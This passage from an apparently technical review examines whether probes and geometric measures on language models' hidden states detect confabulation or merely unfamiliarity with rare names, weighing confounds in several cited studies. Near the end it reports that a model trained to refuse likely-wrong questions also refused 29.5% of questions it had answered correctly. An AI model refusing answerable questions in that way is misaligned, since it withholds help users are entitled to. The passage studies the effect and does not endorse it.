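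Dies and colleagues gave the made-up statements the same distribution of letter pairs as real or fictional ones, which controls for spelling but not for frequency. "Bikini Bottom" is a common phrase, unlike "Norminsk", and the made-up statements were the least familiar according to the models' own predictions. The study also measured stability rather than effective dimensionality, so its evidence about spread is only indirect.

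### Evidence for a signal of correctness

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found much stronger separation between true and false answers than Servedio and colleagues did. They trained probes on TruthfulQA answers in 11 models and got AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. In a reduced space, the probes did best with two to eight directions, chosen using the labels, and got worse with more. For GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32.

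These two to eight dimensions are not a measure of effective dimensionality, because they include only the directions that help to tell true answers from false ones. Cho and colleagues found that a simple comparison of distances worked about as well as a trained probe:

$$\text{confidence}(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}+e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}$$

Here $x$ is an answer's hidden state projected onto the chosen directions, and $\mu_c$ and $\mu_i$ are the averages for correct and incorrect answers. The two groups differ mainly in their averages. Groups with the same shape have the same centred participation ratio however far apart they are, so a measure of spread could miss this difference completely.

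The measures of spread performed poorly. Local intrinsic dimension had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, and the Hidden Score reached at most 0.53 with GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.79 for distance to the two averages. Only the distance method had labelled examples to learn from, but even without that comparison, an AUROC near 0.5 is close to chance.

Steering suggests that the correctness direction affects answers, at least modestly. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 61% when the researchers steered against the direction and 52% when they steered along it. Steering along random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

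Each true answer is paired with a false answer to the same question, so familiarity with the question's subject cannot explain these results. Length alone scored 0.54, and a probe tested on new paraphrases of the answers scored 0.926. But these checks do not measure token frequency or combination frequency. TruthfulQA's misconceptions may contain more common phrases than its true answers, and paraphrasing may not remove that difference. Marín's classifier could partly separate the misconceptions from the true answers using only their text. Detecting misconceptions is also a different task from detecting confabulation.

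Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred poorly, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, which is better evidence of a shared signal than any result on TruthfulQA alone.

Probes have had a more practical success on long answers that models write themselves. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that scores every token and assigns each name, date or citation the highest score among its tokens. With Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and training small additions to the model along with the probe raised this to 0.90. An adapted version of semantic entropy reached 0.71.

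Frequency could affect this result through the labels. Obeso and colleagues had a language model with web search check each entity, and counted the entity as hallucinated if the search found no support or too little information. A real but obscure person is more likely to be labelled hallucinated than a famous one. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling process wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

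Scoring a name by its highest-scoring token may produce more false alarms for longer names. If each token of a genuine name had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a two-token name would trigger a false alarm about 10% of the time, and an eight-token name about 34% of the time. Rare names often split into more tokens, so they could trigger more false alarms for this reason alone.

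The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, which rare names cannot explain. But a probe trained on one model could detect hallucinations in text written by another. The reading model has no access to the writing model's hidden states, so the probe must be responding to the text and to the reading model's knowledge about it. One obvious candidate is that model's familiarity with the names. A test on entities matched for frequency would show how much of the 0.87 depends on this familiarity.

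### Rarity as both a confound and a cause

Rarity can change hidden states directly and also leads to missing knowledge, so adjusting for it can remove real signal along with the confound. To see how large the loss can be, suppose rarity and missing knowledge correlate at 0.9. One geometric score responds only to missing knowledge and another only to rarity, and each correlates at 0.8 with what it responds to. The table shows each score's correlation with missing knowledge before and after adjustment for rarity. The rough estimate of rarity correlates at 0.8 with true rarity.

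| What the score responds to | No adjustment | Adjusted for true rarity | Adjusted for a rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Rarity only | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Before adjustment, the two scores look almost equally good. Adjusting for true rarity shows which one responds only to rarity, but also makes the real detector of missing knowledge look much weaker. If the adjustment uses a rough estimate of rarity instead, the rarity-only score keeps a correlation of 0.49, almost the same as the real detector has after adjustment for true rarity. Wikipedia pageviews are such a rough estimate, especially for obscure people.

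An experiment can separate the effect of a missing answer from that of an unfamiliar name by keeping the name the same and changing the information in the prompt. A researcher could write two short texts about the same invented person, one giving a birthplace and the other a profession, and follow each text with a question about either fact. Each text would appear once with a question it answers and once with a question it doesn't, and each question would appear once with its answer and once without. The name would be equally rare throughout, so a consistent geometric difference would have to come from whether the prompt contained the requested information. However, information in the prompt may not affect hidden states in the same way as facts learned in training.

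How much to adjust for rarity depends on the purpose. A claim that confabulation itself changes the shape of hidden states requires evidence that rarity cannot produce the same change. A detector meant only to warn users can still use rarity as a predictor, but its developers should check that it outperforms a simple popularity lookup, which reached 0.87 for unassociated errors in Llama.

### When a familiarity detector helps and when it misleads

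Detecting unfamiliar subjects is useful when a false alarm does little harm. For example, a system could search the web whenever it detects an unfamiliar subject, and a false alarm would only cause an unnecessary search. The benefit is greatest for obscure subjects. Only 5% of Llama's answers were correct for the least popular third of subjects that Cheang and colleagues tested. A signal from the model can also work where a popularity lookup cannot, such as for a misspelled name or a person without a Wikipedia page.

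Detection is less reliable for popular subjects. In the most popular group, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of correct answers and matches the last-token AUROCs of 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. If its scores are normally distributed with equal variance, then in every 100 answers it would catch about 27 of the 34 unassociated errors but only 4 of the 14 associated ones. About 27% of the answers it left unflagged would still be wrong. This estimate is probably optimistic, because each AUROC comes from a probe trained on one kind of error, and familiarity varies less among popular subjects.

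Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors. The model then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. There were also false alarms, as it refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

A familiarity signal can also mislead when the answer is in the prompt. If a doctor asks about a patient whose record is attached, the model may answer correctly even though the patient's name is unfamiliar to it. The opposite problem occurs when a model recognises a person but lacks a particular fact about them, such as a birthday. High familiarity may then lead it to answer anyway, and the detector will give no warning. A user who relies on those warnings could be more likely to believe a false answer, such as that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, than a user with no detector.
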